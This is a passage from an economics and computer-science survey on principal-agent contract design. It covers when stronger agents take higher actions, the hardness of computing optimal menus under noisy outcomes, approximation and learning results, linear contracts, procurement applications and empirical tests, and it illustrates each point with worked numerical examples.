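Alon and colleagues extend the condition to a continuum of types. Since there are only finitely many actions, a monotone assignment divides the types into intervals that share an action. A type on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between what the principal intends for each side, or a nearby type would switch. Payoffs are linear in the cost per unit, so checking the types at the two ends of each interval is enough. In the example, the highest cost per unit in an interval of types that shares action 2 can therefore be at most 3.5 times the lowest.

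Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, handle hidden types and hidden actions by solving the two problems separately where possible, which they call decoupling. They first find the cheapest way to get a known type to take a given action and end up with a given payoff, then choose the actions and payoffs as if only the type were hidden. Under the resulting contracts, some type may still gain by combining a false report with a different action, and the paper provides simple tests for this. Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025), in *Who and How?*, build such deviations into the contract by also specifying what an agent should do after a false report. In their setting, where hidden actions are flexible, a generalised monotonicity condition is part of the full characterisation of incentive compatibility.

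### Agents who differ in productivity

So far, we have assumed that the same action gives every agent the same chances of each outcome. Without this assumption, the monotone-action property can fail even if costs obey increasing differences. Here is an invented example with two agents who each either succeed or fail at a task.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without effort | 0.2 | 0.7 |
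| Chance of success with effort | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cost of effort | 3 | 2 |

The strong agent has a lower cost of effort than the weak agent and is more likely to succeed at either effort level. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 6 for success. Effort raises the weak agent's expected bonus by 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is more than its cost of 3. It raises the strong agent's by only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than its cost of 2. So only the weak agent makes the effort, and it ends up more likely to succeed than the strong agent.

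The proof breaks down because the expected payments no longer cancel. With a bonus of b, the strong agent's gain from effort minus the weak agent's is

(0.2b − 2) − (0.6b − 3) = 1 − 0.4b.

The 1 is the strong agent's cost advantage, and the 0.4b is how much more effort raises the weak agent's expected bonus than the strong agent's. When b is above 2.5, effort has a higher net payoff for the weak agent. The weak agent works for a bonus of at least 5 and the strong agent for a bonus of at least 10, so only the weak agent works for a bonus between these amounts. If effort raised the strong agent's chance of success at least as much as the weak agent's, no positive bonus would get only the weak agent to work.

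With only two actions and two outcomes, we can still rank the agents by the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success. This ratio is 3/0.6 = 5 for the weak agent and 2/0.2 = 10 for the strong one, so the agent most people would call strong ranks as the weaker of the two. Bollini and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to rank the types in their task-assignment problem.

With more outcomes, there may be no way to rank the agents. Suppose effort costs each of two salespeople 1. One salesperson's effort raises the chance of a medium sale by 0.5, and the other's raises the chance of a large sale by 0.5. A bonus of 3 for medium sales induces only the first to exert effort, while a bonus of 3 for large sales induces only the second. Under any ordering of the agents and actions, one of these contracts violates the property.

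The literature covers agents who differ in their costs and agents who differ in their outcome probabilities. In the model of Guruganesh and colleagues, costs are known and types differ in the outcome probabilities of their actions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025), in *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, contrast the model of Alon and colleagues, where the type only multiplies the cost of effort, with the general problem, where costs and probabilities can depend on the type in any way. Gottlieb and Moreira show in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* that if there are only two possible outputs, a single contract is optimal for risk-neutral agents with limited liability, however their costs and probabilities differ. So a menu would not help the principal in the bonus example, although the menu of Alon and colleagues does help with more than two outcomes.

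### When the work is random too

In the model of Alon and colleagues, the cost of the agent's chosen action is certain and only the payment is random. In some jobs, agents don't know what work will be required when they accept the job, and increasing differences are then no longer enough to guarantee that stronger agents choose higher actions. Suppose three agents choose between a regular shift, which always requires action 1, and a standby shift, which requires action 2 half the time and nothing otherwise.

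| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of action 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of action 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Average cost of the standby shift | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

These invented costs obey increasing differences. The gaps between agents 1 and 2 are 2 and 3, and those between agents 2 and 3 are 1 and 3. If the regular shift pays 5 and the standby shift pays 5.25, agents 1 and 3 each gain 0.25 by choosing standby. Agent 2 chooses the regular shift because standby costs it 0.5 more. Only the middle agent chooses differently, so the monotone-action property fails however the two shifts are ordered.

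*Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2022) identifies which preferences rule this out for every set of lotteries. The condition is that, for any two lotteries, the difference in expected utility changes sign at most once as the type rises. Apart from complications with ties, this is equivalent to requiring that if a weak and a strong type both choose an option, so does every type in between. It is also equivalent to being able to order the lotteries so that higher types always choose weakly higher ones.

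Their theorem states that a utility function v(a,θ), for outcome a and type θ, has this property if and only if it has the form

v(a,θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once, and the importance of f₁ relative to f₂ shifts in only one direction as the type rises. An agent with such preferences needs only two numbers to evaluate a lottery, the averages of g₁ and g₂. If there is a lowest and a highest type, the theorem has a simpler form. After rescaling, every type's utility must be a weighted average of the lowest and highest types' utilities, with a weight on the highest type that never falls as the type rises.

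The agents on shifts fail this test because agent 2's costs for actions 1 and 2 require different weights. Its cost of 2 for action 1 is a weighted average of agent 1's and agent 3's costs with a weight of two thirds on agent 3, but its cost of 5 for action 2 requires a weight of one half. The agents in the earlier three-agent example, with costs per unit of effort of 4, 2 and 1, pass because a weight of two thirds on agent 3 gives agent 2's cost for every action.

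For agents who value money one for one, the theorem implies that costs must have the product form, in which the cost of an action is the effort it requires times the agent's cost per unit of effort, plus any expense that is the same for everyone. An earlier version of the work, *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (2019), gives the corresponding result for a buyer who gets quantity q for a payment t. If the buyer's payoff is g(q)f(θ) − t, choices among all lotteries are ordered if and only if f is monotonic in θ. With the product form, agents compare jobs by average pay and average effort, and stronger agents choose jobs with weakly more effort on average. As with increasing differences, the restriction becomes severe only with three or more types.

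The theorem's condition is stronger than necessary when a principal pays for noisy outcomes, because it covers lotteries over the work as well as over the pay. When only the pay is random, each of the agent's options combines one action with a lottery over payments, and the agent cares only about the average payment. If the three agents above chose between action 1 and action 2, with no lottery over actions, their choices would be in order however random the pay. Kartik and colleagues give Spence's job market as a case where lotteries matter, because a given education leads to an uncertain wage. But if workers care only about the average wage, and everyone with the same education faces the same wage lottery, it is enough there too that the gap between workers' education costs grows with the level of education.

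Increasing differences are enough even when the work is random, provided the principal offers only jobs that can be ranked from lighter to heavier. One job is heavier than another if, for every action, it is at least as likely to require that action or a higher one. The average cost gap between two agents is then at least as large for the heavier job, so the weak form of the monotone-action property holds. Kartik and colleagues trace this case to Topkis. The regular and standby shifts cannot be ranked this way, because standby is more likely to require action 2 but also more likely to require nothing.

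Single crossing without increasing differences is less robust to averaging. Suppose a weaker and a stronger agent would each gain 2 from moving to a higher action in a good market, but in a bad market the weaker agent would lose 1 and the stronger agent 3. Single crossing holds in each market, because both agents gain or both lose. If the two markets are equally likely, the weaker agent gains 0.5 on average and the stronger agent loses 0.5, so only the weaker agent moves up. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, restate a theorem by Quah and Strulovici that gives the missing condition. If the weaker agent loses in one market and gains in another, the ratio of loss to gain must not be higher for the stronger agent. Here it rises from 1/2 to 3/2. Increasing differences need no such condition, because a stronger agent who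 gains more from the higher action in every market also gains more on average.

These results all rank types along a single line, but agents who differ in several traits, such as speed and accuracy, have no such ranking. Kartik and Kleiner (2024), in *Convex Choice*, instead require that if two types make the same choice, so does any type whose traits are a weighted average of theirs. For choices among lotteries, they find that a version of single crossing for several traits holds only if either a single dimension captures the differences in preferences, or utility is linear in the traits apart from a term that is the same for every type.

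## Does ranking agents by ability make the best contract easy to compute under noise?

When the principal sees each agent's action, increasing differences turn an NP-complete problem into one that a short dynamic programme can solve, but ranking the agents helps much less if the principal sees only a noisy outcome. With noise, finding the best contract for agents who differ only in their cost per unit of effort is essentially as hard as finding it for agents who differ in every respect. The ranking still helps if there are few actions, the principal can accept a small loss, or costs are spread out enough for a simple commission to work well.

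### Few actions or evenly spread costs

Alon and colleagues give a fast algorithm for problems with a small, fixed number of actions. It considers only monotone assignments, in which stronger types exert at least as much effort as weaker ones, because no others are implementable. With 100 types and three actions plus the zero action, there are about 10⁶⁰ assignments, but only 176,851 are monotone. For each of these, a linear programme finds the cheapest menu or shows that there is none. The algorithm then picks the assignment that earns the principal the most. The number of monotone assignments grows very quickly with the number of actions, so this search is practical only when there are few actions.

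Alon and colleagues also solve the problem when the cost per unit of effort, c, is uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum so high that the principal cannot profit from the weakest type. The probability of a cost below c, divided by the density at c, then equals c, so the virtual cost per unit is 2c. If the principal could observe actions, it would want each type to take the action that maximizes expected reward minus 2c times the effort. Alon and colleagues prove that some payments lead each type to choose this action even when actions are hidden.

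One contract that does so pays the agent half of every reward. The agent then maximises half the expected reward minus c times the effort, which is half of what the principal wants to maximise. In the example with efforts of 1, 3 and 10 and expected rewards of 10, 20 and 30, suppose that costs per unit of effort are spread evenly between 0 and 12. Types below 5/7 take action 3, types from 5/7 to 2.5 take action 2, types from 2.5 to 5 take action 1, and the rest do nothing.

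This approach can fail for other distributions. Suppose weaker types are more common, with a density proportional to 1 + c. Maximising virtual surplus then assigns action 2 to types between about 0.80 and 3.08. The weakest of these types has a cost per unit 3.8 times that of the strongest, but in this example types can share action 2 only if the ratio is at most 3.5. So no menu can implement this assignment, even though it is monotone.

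Alon and colleagues left open how to find the best contract for distributions other than the uniform one. They had some reason to hope the problem would be easy, because auctions are often easy to design when bidders differ in a single number and hard when they differ in several.

### Differing in one number or in many

In *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*, Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that ranking agents by ability does not make the best contract easy to compute under noise. They convert any problem in which costs and outcome probabilities vary arbitrarily with an agent's type into one in which types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. If the original problem has n types and m actions, the new one has n + 1 types, nm + 1 actions and one extra outcome. A contract or menu that earns a given fraction of the best possible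 payoff in the new problem can be converted quickly into one that earns almost the same fraction in the original. An optimal solution to the new problem converts into an optimal solution to the original.

In the new problem, every type can take every action, so Castiglioni and colleagues space the costs exponentially to steer each type towards the actions it had in the original problem. The following small example uses a factor of 100 between two types.

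In the original problem, each type has one action, which costs 1 and leads to a payment of 3. The translation leaves the strong type's action unchanged and sets that type's cost per unit of effort to 1. It sets the weak type's cost per unit to 100. The weak type's action now takes 0.0001 units of effort and leads to its old outcome one time in a hundred. Otherwise it leads to a new outcome that is worth nothing and pays nothing.

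| | Strong type's action | Weak type's action |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Expected payment | 3 | 0.03 |
| Strong type's payoff | 2 | 0.0299 |
| Weak type's payoff | −97 | 0.02 |

Each type prefers its own action, because the strong type's action takes too much effort for the weak type, and the weak type's action leads to payment too rarely to attract the strong type. The weak type's payoff falls from 2 to 0.02, and the principal's earnings from that type also shrink by a factor of 100. To compensate, the translation raises the weak type's probability relative to the strong type's by the same factor. It also adds a type whose costs are so high that it never works. This type is so common that the principal cannot afford to pay much for the worthless outcome.

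Choices remain monotone because weaker types take actions that need far less effort. But each type may have had many actions in the original problem, and monotonicity does not determine which of them it should take now, so choosing among them is as hard as before.

The separation is imperfect because a type that gains almost nothing from its own actions may take an action meant for a weaker type. Castiglioni and colleagues show that the principal earns very little from such a type and therefore loses little when the solution is converted back.

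The translation carries earlier hardness results over to agents who differ only in their cost per unit of effort. Unless P = NP:

- no fast algorithm can guarantee a single contract that earns even 1/√n of the best possible payoff, for n types, or more generally 1/n raised to any power below 1;
- no fast algorithm can guarantee a menu that earns any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, however small.

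Both results hold even if virtual costs increase with actual costs, a condition that would make ironing unnecessary if actions were visible. They do not contradict the fast algorithm for a fixed number of actions, because the translation multiplies the number of actions by the number of types.

This difficulty goes away if the principal can use lotteries, where the agent reports a type and the principal draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. Castiglioni and colleagues note that earlier work gives fast algorithms for finding the best menu of lotteries, whether types differ in one number or in many. They focus on menus without lotteries partly because assigning people contracts at random may be impractical.

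### How much a menu can add

Guruganesh and colleagues asked whether a menu can earn more than a constant multiple of what the best single contract earns. Castiglioni and colleagues show that it can, even if types differ only in their cost per unit. In their construction, a menu earns at least m/24 times as much as any single contract, where m is the number of actions. The ratio is always at most order m, so this construction is the worst case up to a constant factor.

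The construction gives each type a narrow action and a broad one. Both actions have the same chance of a success worth 1 to the principal, and the same chance of producing the type's marker, an outcome worth nothing. The broad action can also produce every other type's marker. Without the exponential scaling and with rounder numbers, the costs for three types might be as follows.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
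|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the narrow action | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Cost of the broad action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrow action creates a surplus of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and the broad action creates none. Types with a smaller surplus are more common, so each type matters equally to the principal.

With a menu, the principal can offer each type a contract that pays only for that type's own marker. The broad action then costs the agent more without raising its pay, so every type takes its narrow action, and the principal can keep half of each surplus.

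A single contract has to pay for several markers at once. To keep half of type 1's surplus, the principal can pay at most 0.95 for a success and type 1's marker together. Type 2 needs at least 0.99 to work, so its marker must pay at least 0.04. But type 3 can also collect this 0.04 by taking the broad action, which costs it only 0.001 more than the narrow one. The principal can earn a substantial part of the surplus from at most two types, however many types there are.

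This matters in practice because menus seem to be rare in some industries. Castiglioni and colleagues quote Bajari and Tadelis, who found that the literature on construction and engineering describes mostly simple fixed-price and cost-plus contracts.

### Why monotonicity stops helping

The principal may be unable to implement a monotone assignment when actions are hidden, because it can pay only for outcomes. With fewer outcomes than actions, it cannot set every action's expected payment as it would like. The problems that Castiglioni and colleagues construct have many more actions than outcomes.

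They also prove a positive result for when payments can be negative and the outcome probabilities have full rank. Full rank means that no action's probabilities are a weighted sum of the other actions' probabilities, even with negative weights, so there must be at least as many outcomes as actions. Under these conditions, the principal can choose any expected payment for each action and solve linear equations to find payments for outcomes that produce it. It can therefore compute the best assignment as if actions were visible and implement it with a single contract, which earns at least as much as any menu, even one with lotteries.

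The example with efforts of 1, 3 and 10 does not have full rank, because action 2 is an even mixture of actions 1 and 3. Suppose instead that action 2 leads to the small and large outcomes with probability 0.4 each, and to a new medium outcome, worth 20, with probability 0.2. Its expected reward is still 20, but the principal can now change the expected payment for action 2 without changing those for actions 1 and 3.

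The two equally likely types have costs per unit of 1 and 4. If the principal could see actions, it would pay 4 for action 1, which the weak type would take, and 13 for action 3, which the strong type would take. It would earn (6 + 17)/2 = 11.5 on average. It could pay at most 6 for action 2, because the strong type would otherwise prefer it to action 3.

To do the same when actions are hidden, the principal must pay 4 for the small outcome and 13 for the large one. These payments alone give action 2 an expected payment of 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 13 = 6.8, which is too much. A fine of 4 for the medium outcome lowers it to 6. This single contract earns 11.5, whereas in the original example the best single contract earned 10 and Alon and colleagues' menu earned 11.

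The fine shows why the result needs payments that can be negative. Fines can become very large when the probabilities only just have full rank. For example, if the medium outcome had a probability of 0.02, and the small and large outcomes 0.49 each, the fine would have to be 116.5. Castiglioni and colleagues leave open whether full rank alone or negative payments alone would be enough for some positive result.

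Economists have also looked for other conditions that make the problem tractable. According to Alon and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Chade and Swinkels studies a similar model with a continuum of actions and assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, under which more effort makes the better of any two outcomes relatively more likely. Chade and Swinkels decouple hidden actions from hidden types, as in their later work with Castro-Pires, and give two sufficient conditions under which they can solve for the optimal menu. The likelihood ratio property is not enough when there are only a few actions, since the original example has this property and yet no menu can get both types to take action 2.

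### Accepting a small loss

The hardness results above concern fractions of the best possible payoff. Bernasconi and colleagues instead study additive approximation, where the goal is a contract that earns at most a fixed amount ε less than the best single contract, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If types differ only in their cost per unit, the problem has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that for every fixed ε there is an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. If types can differ in any way, no such scheme exists unless P = NP.

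The algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the possible costs per unit into intervals of length δ, and treat all types in an interval as if they had the cost at its midpoint.
2. Find the best contract for this short list of types.
3. Give the agent an additional small share α of what the contract leaves the principal from each outcome.

The first step works because similar types have similar incentives. If no action takes more than one unit of effort, the cost of any action differs by at most δ between two types in the same interval, so an action that is best for one type is nearly best for the other. But a nearly indifferent agent might still switch to an action that is much worse for the principal. The third step limits this danger because an agent who gains at most δ by switching, but loses a share α of any fall in the principal's earnings, will not switch if those earnings would fall by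 more than δ/α.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most 4√δ when α = √δ. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes 1,600 intervals, and the running time grows roughly as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of intervals. The result is therefore of theoretical interest but does not give a practical method for achieving small losses.

A fully polynomial scheme would be more useful because its running time would also grow only polynomially in 1/ε. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that none exists unless P = NP. They translate the set cover problem, which asks whether k sets from a given list together contain every element, into a contract problem. Each element becomes a type and each set becomes an outcome. The principal can get a type to do useful work by paying for any set that contains its element. An extra type with no costs collects payments for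 all the sets, so the principal wants to pay for as few as possible.

The exponential spacing of Castiglioni and colleagues would not work in this proof. It makes the principal's payoff so small that paying nothing is already within ε of the best. Bernasconi and colleagues space the types more gently. In a simplified version, action j earns a payment of 1 with probability 1/(2j) and takes 1/(4j²) units of effort, and type i has a cost per unit of i. Its payoff from action j is

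1/(2j) − i/(4j²),

which is largest when j = i. Type 2, for example, gets 0 from action 1, 0.125 from action 2 and 0.111 from action 3. Each type still prefers its own action, but by a smaller margin, so the proof has to account for the temptation of neighbouring actions more carefully.

### Learning the contract from experience

So far, the principal has known how common each type is. Bernasconi and colleagues also study a principal who does not know this but deals with T agents in turn. The principal offers each agent a contract and sees the outcome before choosing the next agent's contract. Its regret is how much more, on average, the best fixed contract would have earned over all T rounds than the principal earns while learning.

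If types differ only in their cost per unit, an algorithm can keep regret over T agents to order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the problem. Ignoring those factors, the average loss per agent is 0.1 after 10,000 agents and 0.01 after 100 million. If types can differ in any way, a lower bound by Zhu and colleagues implies that with ten outcomes, regret can grow at least as fast as T^(11/12). Ignoring the same factors, the average loss after 100 million agents would be about 0.2.

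The improvement comes from learning about types instead of testing contracts one at a time. The algorithm divides costs into about √T intervals. The principal can calculate what any contract would earn from a type in each interval, so it only needs to learn the probability of each interval. Every outcome gives information about these probabilities, and therefore about contracts the principal has never tried.

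This method requires the density of types to have an upper limit, because otherwise many types could cluster at a point where a small change in cost changes the agent's action. It also assumes that no payment exceeds 1. The algorithm needs relatively few agents, but it takes a great deal of computing because it chooses from a list of contracts that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Under these assumptions, and with a known density limit, finding a contract within η of the best takes a number of agents proportional to 1/η⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many agents.

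Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, argues that learning can be easier if effort varies continuously. Suppose a task either succeeds or fails, and the agent's effort equals the chance of success. The principal offers the agent a share of the reward and keeps the rest. Raising the share the principal keeps lowers the agent's effort, just as raising a price lowers demand. Finding the best share is therefore the same problem as finding the best price for a good with unknown demand. If the principal's payoff has a single, smooth peak, regret is at most of order √(T log T).

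### When a commission is nearly enough

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of every reward. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2023), Alon, Dütting, Li and Talgam-Cohen show that linear contracts are nearly optimal if the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's cost per unit of effort. When costs are spread evenly from 0, a share of one half is exactly optimal, as shown above.

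In the example with a density proportional to 1 + c, a linear contract does well even though no menu can implement the assignment that maximises virtual surplus. The average maximum virtual surplus is still an upper limit on what any menu can earn, and with costs between 0 and 12 it is about 1.568. A contract that pays the agent 63% of every reward earns about 1.566. The virtual cost in this example is always between 1.5 and 2 times the actual cost, so a fixed share leads most types to choose the action that maximises virtual surplus.

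A linear contract does less well if there are only two types, equally likely, with unit costs of 1 and 4. The best one pays 40% of the reward and earns 9, compared with 10 for the best single contract and 11 for the menu. Castiglioni and colleagues note that with m actions, the best linear contract earns at least a fraction of order 1/m of what the best menu earns, even in the worst case. Their example with markers shows that no other kind of single contract can guarantee a higher-order fraction.

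## When is the assumption reasonable, and how can it be tested?

Increasing differences are most plausible when they follow from a simpler assumption. In the product form, they follow from assuming that agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort. In government procurement, they follow from assuming that effort is equally unpleasant for every firm but some firms start from a better position.

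### Cost-based procurement

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, study a regulator who can observe a firm's production cost but not how the firm achieved it. A low cost may reflect good technology or hard work. Garrett (2020), in *Payoff Implications of Incentive Contracting*, uses a simplified version. The firm has an innate cost b, which only the firm knows, and can bring its production cost down to C by exerting effort b − C. The government reimburses C and adds a payment t(C), so the firm ends up with

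t(C) − ψ(b − C).

Here ψ is the disutility of effort. It is the same function for all firms and is convex, so each further unit of effort is at least as unpleasant as the one before.

In a common contract, the actions are cost targets, and a tighter target is a higher action. Suppose two firms have innate costs of 10 and 8, and ψ(e) = e²/2.

| Cost target | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disutility to the firm with innate cost 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
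| Disutility to the firm with innate cost 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

(Garrett assumes that a firm can let its cost rise for free, so the efficient firm needs no effort to meet a target of 8 or 9.)

Tightening the target from 7 to 6 requires one more unit of effort from each firm. The less efficient firm is already working harder, so convexity of ψ makes the extra unit at least as costly for it as for the other firm. The difference between their effort costs therefore never shrinks as the target tightens, and it grows if ψ is strictly convex. The monotone-action property then applies without further assumptions, so the more efficient firm always has a production cost at least as low as the other's.

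A more efficient firm need not exert more effort, however. Suppose the government pays 5 for meeting a cost target of 7, and pays 7 for meeting a target of 6. The firm with innate cost 10 chooses the target of 7 and exerts effort 3, while the firm with innate cost 8 chooses the target of 6 and exerts effort 2. Garrett points out that a contract can implement any pattern in which the cost target never falls as innate cost rises. Under the best contract, more efficient firms do exert more effort, because the government lowers the effort of less efficient firms to save rent.

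For ψ(e) = e²/2, the best effort for a firm with innate cost b is 1 − F(b)/f(b), or 0 if this is negative, where F and f again describe the distribution of types. If innate costs are spread evenly between 8 and 10, a firm with cost 8 exerts the efficient effort of 1, a firm with cost 8.5 exerts 0.5, and firms with costs above 9 exert none. Summarizing their 1986 results, Laffont and Tirole (1988) add that the best contract shares cost overruns linearly between the firm and the regulator.

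Later empirical work assumes this structure. As Garrett describes, Gagnepain and Ivaldi apply it to contracts between French municipalities and transport firms, a quarter of which were simply reimbursed for their costs. Abito applies it to American-style rate regulation of electric utilities, using the periods between rate reviews, when firms have the strongest incentive to cut costs. Both studies choose a particular formula for the disutility of effort.

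Garrett studies what an analyst could predict without knowing that formula. A contract that only reimburses costs gives the firm no reason to exert effort, so an analyst can infer the distribution of innate costs from past costs under such contracts. If this distribution is uniform, the government gets at least half of the gains from an optimal incentive contract, whatever the disutility function is. In the example with costs between 8 and 10, it gets exactly half, since the government and the firm each gain 1/12 on average.

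The derivation is less convincing if a firm's innate cost is high because of waste that is easy to cut. Suppose the disutility for the firm with innate cost 10 is only e²/8. Moving from a target of 7 to 6 then raises its disutility by 0.875, compared with 1.5 for the efficient firm. If the tighter target pays 1 more, only the less efficient firm chooses it. Garrett suggests that a common disutility function fits best when firms differ in the price of an input whose quantity does not depend on effort.

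### Differences that should raise doubt

The assumption fails when agents are specialists, who differ in which jobs they do well rather than in overall ability. Suppose a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter can each do any of three jobs. A job in their own trade costs them 1, and a job in another trade costs them 3. If plumbing pays 4.5, wiring pays 4 and joinery pays nothing, the plumber and the carpenter choose plumbing and the electrician chooses wiring. If stronger agents always chose higher actions, the electrician could not rank between the other two, because they both make the same choice and the electrician makes a different one. Other payments rule out the plumber and the carpenter as the middle agent in the same way. However the agents and jobs are ordered, some payments therefore lead a stronger agent to choose a lower action, so the payment formula fails too.

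Ability with several dimensions can have the same effect even if some agents are better at everything. Suppose one job requires two units of speed and one of care, and another requires one unit of speed and two of care. Three agents have the following costs.

| | Cost per unit of speed | Cost per unit of care | Cost of the fast job | Cost of the careful job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
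| Agent 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Agent 2 improves on agent 1 mostly in care, and agent 3 improves on agent 2 only in speed. If the fast job pays 1 more, agents 1 and 3 prefer it and agent 2 prefers the careful job, so monotone choice fails here too. Monotone choice would hold if speed and care improved in the same proportion from each agent to the next, because a single number would then describe each agent.

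When actions are hidden and agents differ in several dimensions, it is also not enough to check that no agent wants to imitate a similar type. *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2011) describes each agent by two numbers, the chance of success with effort and the chance without it. An agent with chances of 0.8 and 0.3 can take the contract meant for an agent with chances of 0.3 and 0.1, make no effort, and succeed as often as the principal expects, even though the two types may be far apart. In some cases, preventing such imitation is so expensive that the principal does best with only two or three contracts, despite a continuum of types.

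Agents who differ only in a fixed cost of taking part are much less of a problem. In the earlier example, travel costs make two agents' costs differ by the same amount at every paid action, which satisfies the weak form of the condition. Choices are therefore still monotone except for ties, and the payment formula still holds. The best contract changes, however, because a weaker agent's action no longer affects how much rent stronger agents receive, so the principal saves nothing by lowering it. The principal should ask for the same efficient action from everyone it hires, and only has to decide how many to hire.

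Wealth matters because an extra payment may be worth less to a rich agent than to a poor one. Suppose each agent values money at the square root of total wealth. A weak agent has no wealth and a strong agent has 16, and actions 1 and 2 pay 4 and 9. The actions cost the weak agent 0.9 and 1.8, and the strong agent 0.3 and 0.9, in the same units as the value of money. Moving from action 1 to action 2 therefore costs the weak agent an extra 0.9 and the strong agent only 0.6, which satisfies increasing differences. But the extra pay is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the weak agent and only 5 − √20 ≈ 0.53 to the strong agent, so the weak agent takes action 2 and the strong agent takes action 1.

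If both agents had the same wealth, monotone choice would still hold. Only the payment formula would change. It would give the utility that each payment must provide, and the principal would have to convert that utility into money. Monotone choice also holds if stronger agents are poorer, as long as higher actions pay more.

When outside options improve with ability, strong agents may refuse a contract that weaker ones accept. In the three-agent example, agent 1's costs for the three paid actions are 4, 8 and 16, and agent 2's are 2, 4 and 8. Suppose agent 2 could earn 3 elsewhere. Giving this up effectively adds 3 to the cost of each paid action, so agent 2's costs become 5, 7 and 11. The differences between agent 1's costs and agent 2's are then −1, 1 and 5. These still increase, so among agents who accept, the stronger one never takes a lower action. But a contract that pays between 4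 and 5 for action 1 and nothing for the others now attracts only agent 1, the weaker agent.

The effect on payments depends on how good the outside option is. The principal would normally pay 4 and 6 to get agent 1 to take action 1 and agent 2 to take action 2.

| Agent 2's outside option | Payment for action 1 | Payment for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |

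If agent 2 has an outside option worth up to 2, the contract doesn't change, because agent 2's rent already covers it. If the outside option is worth 5, the principal has to pay 9 for action 2. Agent 1 could then gain 1 by choosing action 2, which costs it 8, so the principal must give this weaker agent a rent of 1 to keep it on action 1. Economists call these countervailing incentives.

In insurance, outside options naturally depend on type, since riskier customers lose more by staying uninsured. Gottlieb and Moreira find that a monopoly insurer in their model always does best to leave some types without cover.

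### What choices could refute the condition

If we already know which agent is stronger and which action is higher, we can refute increasing differences with a single payment schedule under which the stronger agent strictly prefers the lower action.

When the order of the agents is unknown, the principal can find it by offering to pay for only one action and gradually raising the payment. Stronger agents should accept at lower payments. Repeating this with another action should produce the same ranking, and if it doesn't, the condition fails. The principal can then offer two actions and vary the difference in pay between them. If the condition holds, the agents who accept should switch to the higher action in order of strength, with the strongest switching at the smallest difference.

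An observer who sees only choices, and has no independent ranking, needs more schedules. The plumber, electrician and carpenter show how this works.

| Pay for plumbing, wiring and joinery | Plumber takes | Electrician takes | Carpenter takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4, 0 | Plumbing | Wiring | Plumbing |
| 0, 4.5, 4 | Wiring | Wiring | Joinery |
| 4, 0, 4.5 | Plumbing | Joinery | Joinery |

Each row alone is consistent with some ranking of the workers. But the first row rules out the electrician as the middle-ranked worker, the second rules out the carpenter, and the third rules out the plumber. One of them must rank in the middle, so no ranking is consistent with all three rows.

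Some patterns of choice are inconsistent with any fixed costs, whether or not those costs have increasing differences. Suppose one worker takes A and another takes B under one schedule, and they swap under a different schedule. Unless they are indifferent, their choices under the first schedule mean that moving from A to B costs the first worker more than the second, and their choices under the other schedule mean the opposite. It is more likely that costs have changed or that somebody has misunderstood the terms.

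### A test on stochastic choice data

Real data often record only how frequently people choose each action. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, derives a test for such data. A decision maker receives a private signal about an unknown state, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. The analyst sees neither the utility function nor the signal, but knows how likely each state is, how often the decision maker chooses each action in each state, and how to order the states and actions. In a contract, the state could be the agent's strength at a new job, which the agent can judge only roughly in advance.

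Bhatt asks when such data are consistent with both single crossing in the utility function and the monotone likelihood ratio property in the signals, under which a higher signal makes higher states relatively more likely. The choice data must have the same property, meaning that for any two actions, the odds of the higher one against the lower one rise with the state. This condition is necessary because higher states tend to produce higher signals, which lead to higher actions. Bhatt proves that it is also sufficient by constructing a utility function and signals that generate the data.

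The test is stricter than checking whether stronger agents choose higher actions on average. Suppose the choice frequencies are as follows.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average action rises from 1.7 for weak agents to 2 for strong agents, and strong agents are more likely to choose an action above 1 and more likely to choose action 3. But the odds of action 2 against action 1 fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the data fail the test.

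If the data fail the test, at least one of the two assumptions, single crossing or ordered signals, is wrong, but the test does not show which. Bhatt stresses that single crossing alone restricts such data very little, and that most of the test's restrictions come from combining it with ordered signals. If the agent knows the state, the assumptions imply only that choices rise with the state. The test also treats the payoff from each action as fixed, so testing increasing differences would require data from several schedules.

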